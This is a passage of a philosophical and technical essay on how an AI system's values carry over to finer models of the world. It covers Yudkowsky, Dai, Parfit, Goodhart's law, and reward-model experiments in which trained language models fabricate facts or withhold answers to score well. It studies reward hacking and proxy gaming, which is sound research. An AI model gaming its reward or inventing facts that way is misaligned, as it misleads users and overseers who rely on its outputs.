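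Yudkowsky also explains why despair can seem natural. Human emotions attach to an inborn picture of the world in which warmth is basic, so imagining fast particles does not produce a warm feeling. The lack of feeling comes from how people imagine things and does not show that the particles have no value.

A person torn between these reactions can resolve the conflict either by ceasing to value warmth or by valuing the motion of particles in the way they used to value warmth. Both outcomes are stable, because a person who has reached one has no wish to switch to the other. In the room, a constant score and −|T(x) − 20| are both well-defined functions of the microstate, and neither leads to circular preferences. A desire for consistency is therefore no reason to adopt one over the other.

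Yudkowsky appeals instead to people who have not yet made up their minds, and asks which outcome seems better to them now. He acknowledges that this looks circular, because "better" and "should" are among the concepts that may need rescuing. He answers that the position at least supports itself, since people who adopt it will still think they were right to do so. But despair supports itself in the same way, so the argument depends on the fact that hardly any undecided people want to end up valuing nothing.

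That may be enough for people. Yudkowsky thinks it may be lucky that people cannot rewrite their own minds, because someone who has been half persuaded to give up a value still has the old feelings and may "snap out of it". An AI system that could edit its own goals might have no such feelings to return to. Builders who want it to keep its values through a change of ontology would have to build in the default from the start.

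### What inherits the value

The default works best when X corresponds to a single Y. Yudkowsky imagines people who valued "warmth" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers. The two differ physically, since a fire heats the tongue and a pepper only seems to. People could decide both kinds of warmth are valuable, or change their minds about one of them.

Sometimes the finer model has no counterpart to the thing people valued. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric made warm things good. If they then learned that caloric doesn't exist, it would be absurd for them to look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky recommends going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and starting again from there. He suggests the same for someone who defines goodness as whatever God wants and then stops believing in God.

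Deciding how far back to go is harder. Yudkowsky's character Alice believes in private property, and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air, which belongs to the public. Her belief never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she could reasonably keep it. But the belief that everyone has equal rights historically owes a good deal to the belief that God created all souls equal. People who discarded every moral view with a factual mistake in its history might lose that one. If they kept every moral theory anyone has held, they would keep many that are incoherent or cruel. Yudkowsky describes several policies, from keeping explicit theories wherever possible to keeping only the feelings that came before them. He finds them all internally consistent and does not choose between them. So two people who accept the default could carry the same values into the same new model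 and get different results.

### Wei Dai's doubts

In 2012 Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI alignment, questioned whether people should expect their values to survive translation into a new model of the world. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a model that contains everyday objects and a goal that refers to coins. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The goal cannot process any inputs from the new model, and the robot crashes. The LessWrong wiki's entry on ontological crises allows that an AI system might lose all ability to understand the world, in which case it would pose no threat.

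According to Dai, people's everyday models treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic, and treat someone's pain as a label attached to that person. Physics has no such labels. Dai thinks that people have never translated their values into physics. They keep the everyday model and use a formula from physics when it helps them predict something. This arrangement is clever because nobody has to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. But Dai doubts that it could work in a future where people have vast numbers of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals.

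Yudkowsky argues that people should try to carry their values over. Dai worries that they may try and fail. Evolution assembled human world models piecemeal, so there may be no translation that people would regard as principled, and many people won't accept an arbitrary one. The corridor has the same problem on a small scale. Someone who rejects the score of 0.503 for new cell 3 as arbitrary will find nothing in the old goal that supports a better number.

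Dai also denies that losing faith in God is much of an ontological crisis. A world of gods, people and matter is not very different from one of people and matter, at least compared with a world of particles.

One commenter replied that when a concept has several possible translations, people should keep asking why they care about it until they reach something with an obvious translation. This is good advice when people value a thing for the sake of something else. It helps less with pain, which most people think is bad in itself. Another commenter saw no crisis in everyday life. Dai answered by asking whether animals can feel pain that matters morally, and when a fetus becomes able to.

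### Could she have done otherwise?

Yudkowsky lists moral responsibility among the things that may need rescuing. People usually blame someone for an action only if that person could have done otherwise. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the complete state of the world at any moment allows only one future. An agent with a full physical model would then find no alternatives in it and might conclude that nobody is ever to blame.

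In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) argues that this conclusion confuses two levels of description. Suppose the tenant promised to heat a room, and a complete psychological description of her at noon is compatible with two different microstates of her brain and surroundings.

| Microstate at noon | Her psychological state at noon | What she does at one o'clock |
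|---|---|---|
| m₁ | Remembers the promise, short of money | Turns the heating on |
| m₂ | Remembers the promise, short of money | Leaves the heating off |

Each microstate has only one future, but the tenant's psychological state has two possible futures because it does not specify which microstate she is in. List defines an action as possible for an agent at a given time if some history at the psychological level matches the actual one up to that time and then includes the action. By this definition, the tenant can turn the heating on or leave it off, even though the physics is deterministic.

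These alternatives exist only where the psychological description at one time does not determine the description at later times. Many other groupings also allow several possible futures, such as whether the number of molecules in the left half of a room is odd, and nobody thinks that the room has free will. So List needs more than branching, and he finds it in theories of human behaviour. Decision theory and its successors in psychology describe people as choosing from several options, and adding an option that nobody takes can change what these theories predict. List takes the options to be real because he holds that the best scientific theories of a subject are the best guide to what exists in it. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* compares free will in this respect with the weather and markets.

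On his account, extra physical detail does not threaten free will, but he says a deterministic psychological theory of behaviour would prove him wrong. In such a theory, a person's psychological state would leave only one possible action, so there would be no free will in his sense. He thinks psychologists are unlikely to develop one, because upbringing, genes and similar factors explain only part of the variation in what people do.

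List's critics reply that the tenant is actually in only one of the microstates. If she is in m₂, she would need a different past or different laws of physics to turn the heating on. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) compares her to the player of a video game in which two moves seem possible, although the code already determines which one will happen. On this view, the alternatives appear only because psychology leaves out physical detail. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that List's own assumptions allow determinism to carry over from the physical level to the level of agents.

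List can reply that when we ordinarily ask what someone can do, we don't hold every particle fixed. He cites the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, which the context supplies. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is not asking whether that was possible given the complete history of the murderer's atoms. This seems right about how judges talk, but it doesn't settle whether the alternatives they have in mind are enough to justify blame.

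Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, tests this with two imaginary physicists, Charlie and Dadi. Each wants to win the Nobel Prize before a rival, Afia. They have the same thoughts, doubts and intention, and each kills her. The only difference is that Charlie's mental states could have had another physical basis, which would have led him to spare Afia, while each of Dadi's mental states could have had only one. By List's definition, only Charlie could have done otherwise. If responsibility requires this ability, it could be fair to blame Charlie but not Dadi. Menges finds this implausible because there is no morally relevant difference between the two men.

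Dadi is a strange case, and some people may distrust their intuitions about him, but it is hard to see why an unused physical basis for Charlie's thoughts, which he neither knows about nor controls, should make him more blameworthy. List leans towards the view that free will is necessary for responsibility, but he says his paper is about free will and leaves responsibility aside.

The finer model therefore divides "could have done otherwise" into several claims. Suppose the tenant left the heating off. "She could have turned it on" might mean that she has the general ability to do so, that doing so was compatible with her psychological state at noon, or that doing so was compatible with the complete physical state of the world. In a deterministic world, the first two claims could be true while the third is false. People rarely had to distinguish these claims before, and each of them sounds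 like what they meant.

A translation map could give the truth value of each claim without showing which claims matter for blame. Menges proposes starting with the moral question. We would first decide what kind of blame is at issue, what would make it fair, and how much control that requires, and then ask psychologists whether people have that control. This reverses de Blanc's order, in which the agent finds φ before considering what the old concept was for.

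### One person becomes two

Promises, debts and punishments depend on whether someone is the same person over time. *Personal identity* (Parfit, 1971) challenges the belief that the question "would it still be me?" must always have a definite and important answer.

Suppose surgeons move your brain into a new body, and the person who wakes up has your character and memories. Most people would say you have survived. People have survived losing half their brain, so you would presumably also survive if the surgeons moved only one half and destroyed the other. Now suppose they move each half into a separate body, and both people who wake up have your character and memories. Philosophers call this case fission.

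A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) sets out the difficulty. You would survive if only one half had made it, and the other half's success can't turn your survival into death. But you can't be both people, because they would then be the same person as each other, and they are clearly two people, who may go on to live in different cities. There is also no reason to say that you are one and not the other, because the halves are alike.

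Someone could know everything about the operation and about both patients' minds and still not know what to say. Parfit concludes that your relation to each of them is not identity but contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so identity is not what matters.

The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* distinguish two of the finer relations that remain, both involving memory. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected if they have overlapping memories, and psychologically continuous if a chain of such overlaps links them. A woman of 80 may remember nothing from when she was 20. But if she remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 20, her life stages at 20 and 80 are continuous but not directly connected.

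| Relation | You today and you tomorrow | You and each person after fission | The woman at 20 and at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | Yes | No, according to Parfit | Yes |
| Psychologically continuous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Psychologically connected | Strongly | Strongly | No |
| Only one later person qualifies | Yes | No | Yes |

In everyday life these relations mostly occur together, so nobody had to decide which of them made identity important. Under Yudkowsky's default, value should pass to whatever identity consists of, but here identity consists of several relations, and some can hold without the others.

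Suppose the tenant promises in summer to heat the room all winter, and undergoes fission in the autumn. If the duty to keep a promise follows psychological continuity, both of the resulting people have it, although the landlord expected only one person to heat the room. If the duty requires identity, nobody has it, and the landlord loses a claim because the tenant has two survivors instead of one. If it depends on how strongly people are connected to the person who promised, it also fades in ordinary lives, as memories and character change. Parfit holds that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature. Anyone who agrees may have to reconsider old promises and old crimes, including those of people who never undergo fission.

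The philosopher David Lewis tried to save the idea that identity matters. In his proposal, which Parfit later discussed, two people shared one body and mind from the start and separated at the operation. Each of them survives as one person. The drawback is that one tenant signed the lease but two people made the promise. Lewis and Parfit could agree on every physical and psychological detail of the case and still describe it differently.

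Fission is imaginary, so a defender of the argument about values could say that it lies outside the range of validity of "same person". Within that range, where each person is continuous with only one later person, judging by identity or by continuity leads to the same conclusions, and people can go on using the old concept. This is a fair defence of everyday practice, but it is less reassuring about software minds, which someone might copy, or about the future Dai describes. The computer scientist Conitzer expects superintelligent AI systems to have options that people could not have imagined.

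The comparison with temperature also fails at the edge of the range where the coarse concept is useful. When someone opens a window and the average temperature stops being a useful guide, an agent can forecast better by modelling the molecules. After fission, when one person has become two, the agent can model the neurons and predict everything both people will do, but it still won't know which of them has the obligation to the landlord to keep the room warm.

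## Why a grouping that predicts well can evaluate badly

Fission is imaginary, but prediction and evaluation also come apart in ordinary life. A grouping of microstates is enough for prediction if it closes, so that the present macrostate fixes the next one or at least its probability. It is enough for evaluation if all the microstates in each group have the same value, or nearly the same. If U(x) is the value of microstate x and f(x) is its macrostate, there must be a function u such that

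U(x) = u(f(x)) for every microstate x.

The laws of motion do not appear in this condition, and value does not appear in the condition for closure.

### A faulty timer

Suppose a faulty timer alternates a tenant's heating between 24 hours on and 24 hours off in January. The tenant cares only about being warm.

| Microstate | Next microstate | Value to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Day, heating on | Night, heating on | 1 |
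| Night, heating on | Day, heating off | 1 |
| Day, heating off | Night, heating off | 0 |
| Night, heating off | Day, heating on | 0 |

Grouping the states into day and night predicts perfectly, because night follows day whether or not the heating is on. But each group contains a warm state and a cold one, so an agent that knew only that it was day could do no better than use the average value, 0.5, which is accurate over the long run but wrong on any given day. Grouping the states by whether the heating is on gives the exact value but doesn't close, because heating that is on now may be on or off at the next step.

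In this case only the full list of four states works for both prediction and evaluation. In general, one can start with groups of equal value and keep splitting them until the current group is enough to predict the next one. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig described a version of this in 2003 for agents that choose actions. Two states belong in the same group if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group. An agent can then plan as well with the groups as with the individual states.

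This partly supports the argument about values, because an agent built to pursue a goal has a reason to keep the distinctions that matter to that goal. However, the splitting starts from the agent's own reward. An agent rewarded for turning on the lights at night needs only "day" and "night", and can plan perfectly without distinguishing a warm tenant from a cold one.

### Aware under anaesthesia

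For example, anaesthetists use muscle blockers in 62% of general anaesthetics, partly to make it easier to insert a breathing tube (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026, *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*). These drugs paralyse patients but do not make them unconscious, so a patient given too little anaesthetic may be aware and have no way to show it.

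Asking patients afterwards misses any awareness they don't remember, as *General Anesthesia* points out. The isolated forearm technique, which Michael Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, tests for awareness during anaesthesia. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the blocker, so the drug does not reach that hand, and then asks the patient to squeeze.

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports that 12 of 260 adults at six sites (4.6%) squeezed on command after the breathing tube went in, and 5 of those 12 squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022) found a higher rate among patients aged 18 to 40, with 37 of 338 responding (11%). The rate was 13% among women and 6% among men. None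 of those who responded remembered the commands, according to the University of Sydney's *Improving our understanding of ‘connected consciousness’* (2022).

A recent review, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded. That analysis counted a response at any point while anesthesia was being induced or maintained, whereas the other two studies tested patients only after intubation.

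"Still and silent" is a useful macrostate for a surgeon. It predicts that the patient will not disturb the operation and will remember nothing afterwards. In the 2017 study, the prediction about memory would have been correct even for the patients who reported pain. Yet the macrostate groups those patients with people who felt nothing.

The grouping does not close completely. Half of the responders had signs of a stress response, compared with 2.4% of the others. A few patients do remember, and some of them suffer lasting trauma. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) cites a British national audit that found rates of 1 in 8,000 with muscle blockers and 1 in 136,000 without them.

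Routine monitors only partly separate the two kinds of patient. They convert electrical activity recorded from the scalp into a score, typically from 0 to 100, with higher scores for wakefulness. Before the tube went in, responders in the 2017 study averaged 54 and non-responders 42, with standard deviations of 20 and 14. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, an alarm set at 54 would miss half the responders and go off for about a fifth of the non-responders. Since non-responders outnumbered responders by about 20 to 1, roughly eight in nine alarms would be for non-responders. Pandit notes that the score has fallen as low as 44 in paralysed volunteers who were wide awake.

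Halder and colleagues recorded brain activity in six volunteers who were awake and able to move, awake but paralysed, or paralysed and deeply sedated. They then trained a program to tell the first condition from the last, the usual test for measures of awareness. Several measures separated the two almost perfectly. But when the program used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which reflects how hard a signal is to compress, it classified every segment from the awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. Muscles near the scalp add high-frequency activity to the recording, and the program had apparently learned to detect muscle activity.

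Some finer measures did much better. The strength of the alpha rhythm, a slow oscillation, misclassified only 7% of the awake, paralysed segments. A measure based on the shape of the spectrum at low frequencies classified about 95% of all segments correctly. These results need confirmation, because the team tried 55 measures on only six people and could not verify that the sedated volunteers were unconscious.

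In this case, finer detail corrects the coarse verdict. Everyone already agreed that surgery should not hurt, so people who learn that some motionless, silent patients are in pain can change their verdict without changing their values. In the cases of the chimpanzee and the two people after fission, the extra detail instead left people unsure what their values implied.

Some of the evaluation is still unsettled. Pandit cautions against treating a squeeze as proof of ordinary consciousness. Patients in forearm studies rarely move on their own to alert anyone, and instead wait for a command. In two studies covering 300 patients under similarly light anaesthesia without blockers, nobody responded to commands. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the brain sends out signals to move and gets back no sensation of movement. The ketamine review separates responding to commands,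 experiencing one's surroundings and having any experience at all, which doctors had treated as one when they called a patient "under". A better monitor might distinguish these, but it would not settle how bad it is to suffer pain that one never remembers.

### Does wrongness explain anything?

Tracking awareness can help a system make predictions about patients, because awareness affects stress and occasionally memory. It is less clear that any predictor needs to track wrongness. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that we don't need moral facts to explain our moral judgements. Suppose you turn a corner, see some youths pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and judge at once that this is wrong. Harman can explain your judgement by citing the youths, the cat and your moral outlook, without assuming that the act really is wrong. He contrasts this with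 a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," an observation whose best explanation includes a proton.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that people often explain events by moral facts, as when they explain some of what Hitler did by his depravity. He also asked whether you would have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong. Wrongness supervenes on other facts, so an act that was not wrong would have to differ in some other way. If the youths had been stroking the cat, for instance, you would not have condemned them. So your judgement does depend on whether the act is wrong.

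Harman answered that someone who thinks moral facts have no effects could accept this. The difficulty is general. If a room's thermometer had not read 20 °C, the tenant would probably have felt colder or warmer, but the reading does not cause the tenant to feel that way.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of program explanation sets a more demanding test. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, particular molecules break the glass, and the temperature adds no further impact. But the temperature makes it practically certain that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough to crack it. It "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics physically produce. Explaining the crack by the temperature also shows that the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed, which a list of the actual collisions leaves out.

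Joshua Cohen's 1997 essay on slavery, *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, suggests how injustice might pass a test like this. He argued that the injustice of slavery helped end it, because slavery conflicted with slaves' interests in well-being, autonomy and dignity, which made it harder to sustain. This could be true even where owners and judges believed slavery was just. A critic can reply that the thwarted interests explain everything and that calling slavery "unjust" only adds a moral judgment. Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether thwarting such interests is part of what injustice is, a moral question that a system could leave unanswered and still predict every revolt correctly.

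What people *call* unjust or wrong plainly predicts behaviour, whether or not they are right. Similarly, a surgeon who believes that a patient is unconscious will operate even if the belief is false. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes what an evaluative term correctly applies to from what competent users believe it applies to, since those users can be mistaken.

Training a system to predict people therefore pushes it strongly to learn what they call good, and much more weakly to learn what is good. What people call good can stand in for what is good wherever they are right, but the forearm studies show that people can be wrong even about cases they see every day and care a great deal about getting right.

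### Whether cruelty has a shape

Even if cruelty explains nothing on its own, an agent could still apply the concept if it had a rule for finding cruel acts in its finer model. List's counting argument showed only that supervenience does not guarantee such a rule. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell raised the possibility that evaluative concepts lack one. The acts that count as cruel might have nothing in common that anyone could state, or even recognise, without already understanding cruelty. Simon Blackburn called this shapelessness.

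Väyrynen collects examples from other philosophers. Margaret Little observes that a person may be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt or leaving a friend off a party guest list. A spinal tap hurts more than some of these, yet it is not cruel. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk. Sharing might still be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings, and further facts could keep reversing the verdict.

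"Cruel" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* lists how such concepts combine the two as an open question. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks the description and the evaluation cannot be separated must accept shapelessness, the view that the cases a concept covers share no pattern that can be described in non-evaluative terms. She thinks they must also accept moral particularism, roughly the view that morality does not consist of general principles. In her account, shapelessness would explain why outsiders who did not engage with a community's evaluations could not learn from examples how its members would apply "cruel" to new cases.

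Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn evaluative words from examples. Each speaker meets only a finite number of cases, yet speakers agree about many new ones. Suppose 100 yes-or-no facts describe an act, which allows about 10³⁰ different acts. If half of these were cruel and the cruel ones followed no pattern, someone who had memorised the verdicts on a million acts would still be guessing about the next one. People do much better than guessing, so they must have picked up a pattern.

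The three philosophers also claimed that shapelessness violates the principle that a word applies to things because of how those things are. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), the philosopher Tsu examines this claim and concludes that a particularism committed to shapelessness remains viable.

The argument from learning convincingly shows that some finite rule describes which acts a speaker calls cruel, because the speaker's brain is a finite physical system. The rule may be as long as a description of the brain, however. McDowell's defenders can accept this, because a rule that long would not help someone who lacked the concept see any similarity between cruel acts, and it would reproduce the speaker's mistakes about which acts are cruel.

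Machine learning provides a partial test of the claim about outsiders. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, and its answers matched people's judgements about most new situations. But Delphi was hardly an outsider, because it had also been trained on text in which people praise and blame each other, and the situations were described in ordinary words, many of which already carry an evaluation. A stricter test would describe each situation in purely physical terms.

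Väyrynen accepts that "cruel" may resist definition in other terms but denies that this has anything to do with evaluation. Philosophers have also struggled to define non-evaluative words such as "horse" and "red". In biology, a bodily structure can develop normally after researchers remove a gene, because other genes do the same job. Biologists' categories of structures may therefore match no pattern at the level of genes.

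Väyrynen also points out that shapelessness could mean two things. The weaker claim is that understanding the word "cruel" does not reveal a pattern that can be stated in other terms. Investigation might still find one, as it would if hedonists could show that good things are simply the pleasant ones. The stronger claim is that no such pattern exists. The most he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know.

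If Väyrynen is right, a system that can learn "horse" from examples has no special difficulty learning "cruel". That would support only the part of the argument about values that depends on learning from examples. It would not provide a formula like the one that made temperature easy to recover from a list of molecules. Väyrynen gives "painful" as one example of a concept that may have no definition in other terms.

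### Love, humour and human minds

Energy is useful to anyone who wants to forecast a gas, and John Wentworth stresses that the reason depends on the gas and has very little to do with the observer's mind. One commenter objected that "love" and "humor", unlike energy, may be natural only for minds like ours. The commenter also argues that how people extend their values to new situations depends on how their minds work, so a system that matched today's use of "love" might extend the concept differently as it learned more. The commenter thinks builders would have to aim at what people would want after reflection, and doubts that a system would learn that concept without being taught.

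A defender can reply that human minds are part of the world, so an outside observer can model them too. A deaf historian can work out from letters and reviews which symphonies moved an audience. Similarly, a system that finds nothing funny could learn to predict which jokes will make people laugh. The translation map for "funny" would take two inputs, the joke and a model of the audience. It could work even if funny jokes had nothing in common beyond their effect on the audience.

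The reply seems right about recovering the concept, but the map needs more than an accurate model of people. Someone also has to choose which people count and under what conditions. If a joke gets no laughs from an exhausted audience but works the next evening, most of us would say that it was funny both times and that the first audience was too tired to notice. We exclude tiredness because we already have a view about what makes someone a good judge of jokes. People disagree more seriously about the right conditions for judging cruelty or love, and we can't settle those disagreements just by predicting responses under every condition.

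Another commenter argues that a system with a human-like mind would be more likely to have human value concepts, but that the similarity would not help people point to those concepts inside it. Even a system that understood love perfectly would still need some connection between that concept and its goals.

### No error estimate for values

Physicists can sometimes estimate where a theory will fail before they know what will replace it, because they can write the errors as powers of a small ratio. Ethics has nothing comparable. An estimate of this kind would need a measure of how far a new case is from familiar ones, and some assurance that nearby cases have similar values. One way to state this is that for some constant L,

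|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the distance between the descriptions of x and y.

Such a condition is plausible for room temperature, since a tenant will barely notice a change of a tenth of a degree. But changing a "yes" to a "no" can turn a gift into a theft, although the two words are physically very similar. A small change in the dose of an anaesthetic might make a painless operation agonising. We could define d so that differences in consent and pain count as large distances, but we would have to know in advance which differences mattered.

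In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose that people assign probabilities to moral theories and, where the theories allow it, average the values an act has under each. Suppose you give 60% to a theory on which an act has a value of 10 and 40% to one on which it has a value of −20. The average is −2, with a standard deviation of about 15, which resembles an error bar. The spread would probably be wide for the chimpanzee or the two people after fission, and an agent could treat that as a signal to ask for guidance.

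A narrow spread is less informative. Before anyone had tested patients with a free hand, a utilitarian and a Kantian would have agreed that routine surgery on a still, silent patient hurt nobody. Both would have relied on the same faulty description, so their agreement would have been no evidence that the verdict was right. Ruetsche raised a similar doubt about the renormalisation group, which shows that a result is stable across a collection of theories that may not include the true one. The spread also depends on how the theories' scales compare. If the second theory's unit is worth twice as much as you assumed, the average falls from −2 to −10. MacAskill and his co-authors recognise that some theories cannot be compared this way and suggest handling those with a method closer to voting.

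Another check is to vary something that should not matter and see whether people's judgements change. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that people's verdicts on moral dilemmas depended on the order in which they read the dilemmas, and that the effect was at least as large for professional philosophers as for other people. If the order is morally irrelevant, someone whose verdict on a dilemma changes with the order must be wrong in at least one of the orders.

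Instability in moral judgements therefore reveals some errors, but stability doesn't show that the remaining errors are small. Many slaveholders judged slavery acceptable in case after case, and further cases of the same kind would not have changed their minds. Physicists have a reason to expect the terms an effective theory leaves out to be small, but the stability of a moral judgement gives no such reason to expect its errors to be small.

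People who accept a quantitative theory of value can do somewhat better, provided the theory is right. A hedonist who had assumed that nobody feels pain just after the breathing tube goes in could correct that assumption using the 2017 study, in which 5 of 260 patients, about 2%, reported pain. But the hedonist could not have estimated the error from the old description of patients as still and silent, because somebody first had to think of leaving one hand free to respond. Physicists, by contrast, could roughly estimate from Fermi's constant where his theory would fail, decades before they could produce a W boson.

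## Optimisation outside a concept's range of validity

An automated anaesthetist rewarded only for keeping patients still and silent would have no reason to give an anaesthetic, because a muscle blocker alone would do. The description "still and silent", which hid pain in about one patient in fifty in the 2017 forearm study, could then hide it in all of them.

People who use a concept to describe the world encounter microstates in roughly their usual proportions. An optimiser, a system that searches for high-scoring states, also looks through unusual states and picks whichever scores best.

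Putting the thermometer in lukewarm water, as in the earlier example, produces such a state. If the room has cooled to 5 °C, warming the air to 20 °C takes about 900,000 joules, even ignoring the walls and furniture, while warming a ten-gram sensor takes about 100. The reading normally describes the room well because thermometers are seldom much warmer than the air around them, but the way to raise it with the least energy is to heat only the sensor, which leaves the room cold.

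Using the molecular formula for T as the goal removes this loophole but leaves others. If 95% of the molecules are at 5 °C and the other 5% are near the ceiling at 305 °C, the average is 20 °C. Air left to itself practically never gets into this state. An agent that could control molecules almost as well as Maxwell's demon could put it there, and would have a reason to if it were also told to keep the food on the table cold. We can judge comfort by the average only because nearly all microstates with that average are evenly warm.

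Failures like these are instances of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by cause. Heating the thermometer is causal Goodhart, in which someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to measure. The hot ceiling is closer to extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. Another is a formula fitted to data in a range where some terms are too small to notice, then used to select extreme cases in which those terms matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the problem to extrapolation and notes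 that behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

### Selecting by a flawed measure

Suppose an agent selects states by a measure M = V + E, where V is the state's value and E is the error. If V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), then by symmetry they have the same mean given M = m. The two means add up to m, so the mean of V is m/2.

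Picking the best of 100 random states by M gives an average V of about 1.8, and picking the best of a million gives about 3.4. Picking by V itself would give 2.5 and 4.9. On average, the chosen state is worse than its score suggests, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, but picking from more states still gives a higher V.

The result changes if large errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if E has a heavy tail, V has a sufficiently lighter one and the two are independent, then the mean of V among states scoring at least t approaches V's overall mean as t rises. In the limit, selecting states by M yields no more V on average than picking them at random.

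The table compares the two cases. The values are again standard normal, so their average is 0. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has a single peak at 0.

| Score m | Mean value, normal errors | Mean value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

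If the error is normally distributed, it is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times less likely to exceed 10 than to exceed 5, so a score of 10 most likely combines a value of 5 with an error of 5. If the error is heavy-tailed, it is only about seven times less likely to exceed 10 than to exceed 5, so a score of 10 nearly always comes from an ordinary state with a huge error. Someone who had seen only scores below 3 would have found that a higher score always meant a better state.

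An earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, classes this result as regressional Goodhart because the errors follow the same distribution everywhere. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and value changes. For example, smiles ordinarily indicate happy people, but in a world with far more artificial faces than real ones, they would no longer indicate happiness. A commenter on the post thinks extremal Goodhart is the more realistic worry and that errors independent of value are implausible.

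Allowing value and error to depend on each other can make things better or worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider values and errors that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At high scores, mean value rises with the score at the rate

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

which is positive whenever value varies more than error. For joint normals this rate is the same for ordinary scores as for extreme ones, so a model built on them leaves out changes of regime from the start. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, large errors occur mostly in states with low value, and the errors have a heavy tail. Mean value then falls towards zero, the lowest value the model allows. With one choice of tail, doubling an already high score cuts it to a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value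 alignment*, had called this kind of case strong Goodhart, because further optimisation does harm and is not merely useless.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Kwa and colleagues checked two public reward models for heavy tails, partly by scoring 30,000 random strings of text, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of value should not cause value to decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines others have observed come from errors that depend on value.

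An October 2026 experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues) illustrates such errors. The team trained small Qwen and Llama models for 600 steps against small reward models, which had learned to predict the preferences of two much larger reward models. The average score from the two larger models served as a stand-in for true quality. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in this average score. Quality by this measure levelled off instead of collapsing, which the team attributes to a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

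Both small reward models picked the better answer in about 80% of new comparisons, but training against them had opposite effects. The Qwen reward model favoured confident detail. Models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The Llama reward model favoured displays of diligence. Models trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary answers therefore did not predict the effects of training against them.

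The large reward models can be wrong too, although judges from an unrelated model family agreed with them on about 86% of test comparisons. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured correctness directly in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test after training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

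### Does translation survive optimisation?

Reward models this small are crude, and a system that understood human concepts properly might make a better judge. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth suggests that most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI comes from one assumption. Wentworth expects natural abstractions to hold, so that a capable system's ontology will contain faithful and fairly short translations of most human concepts. He takes Yudkowsky to expect ontologies that are alien at least in the places that matter.

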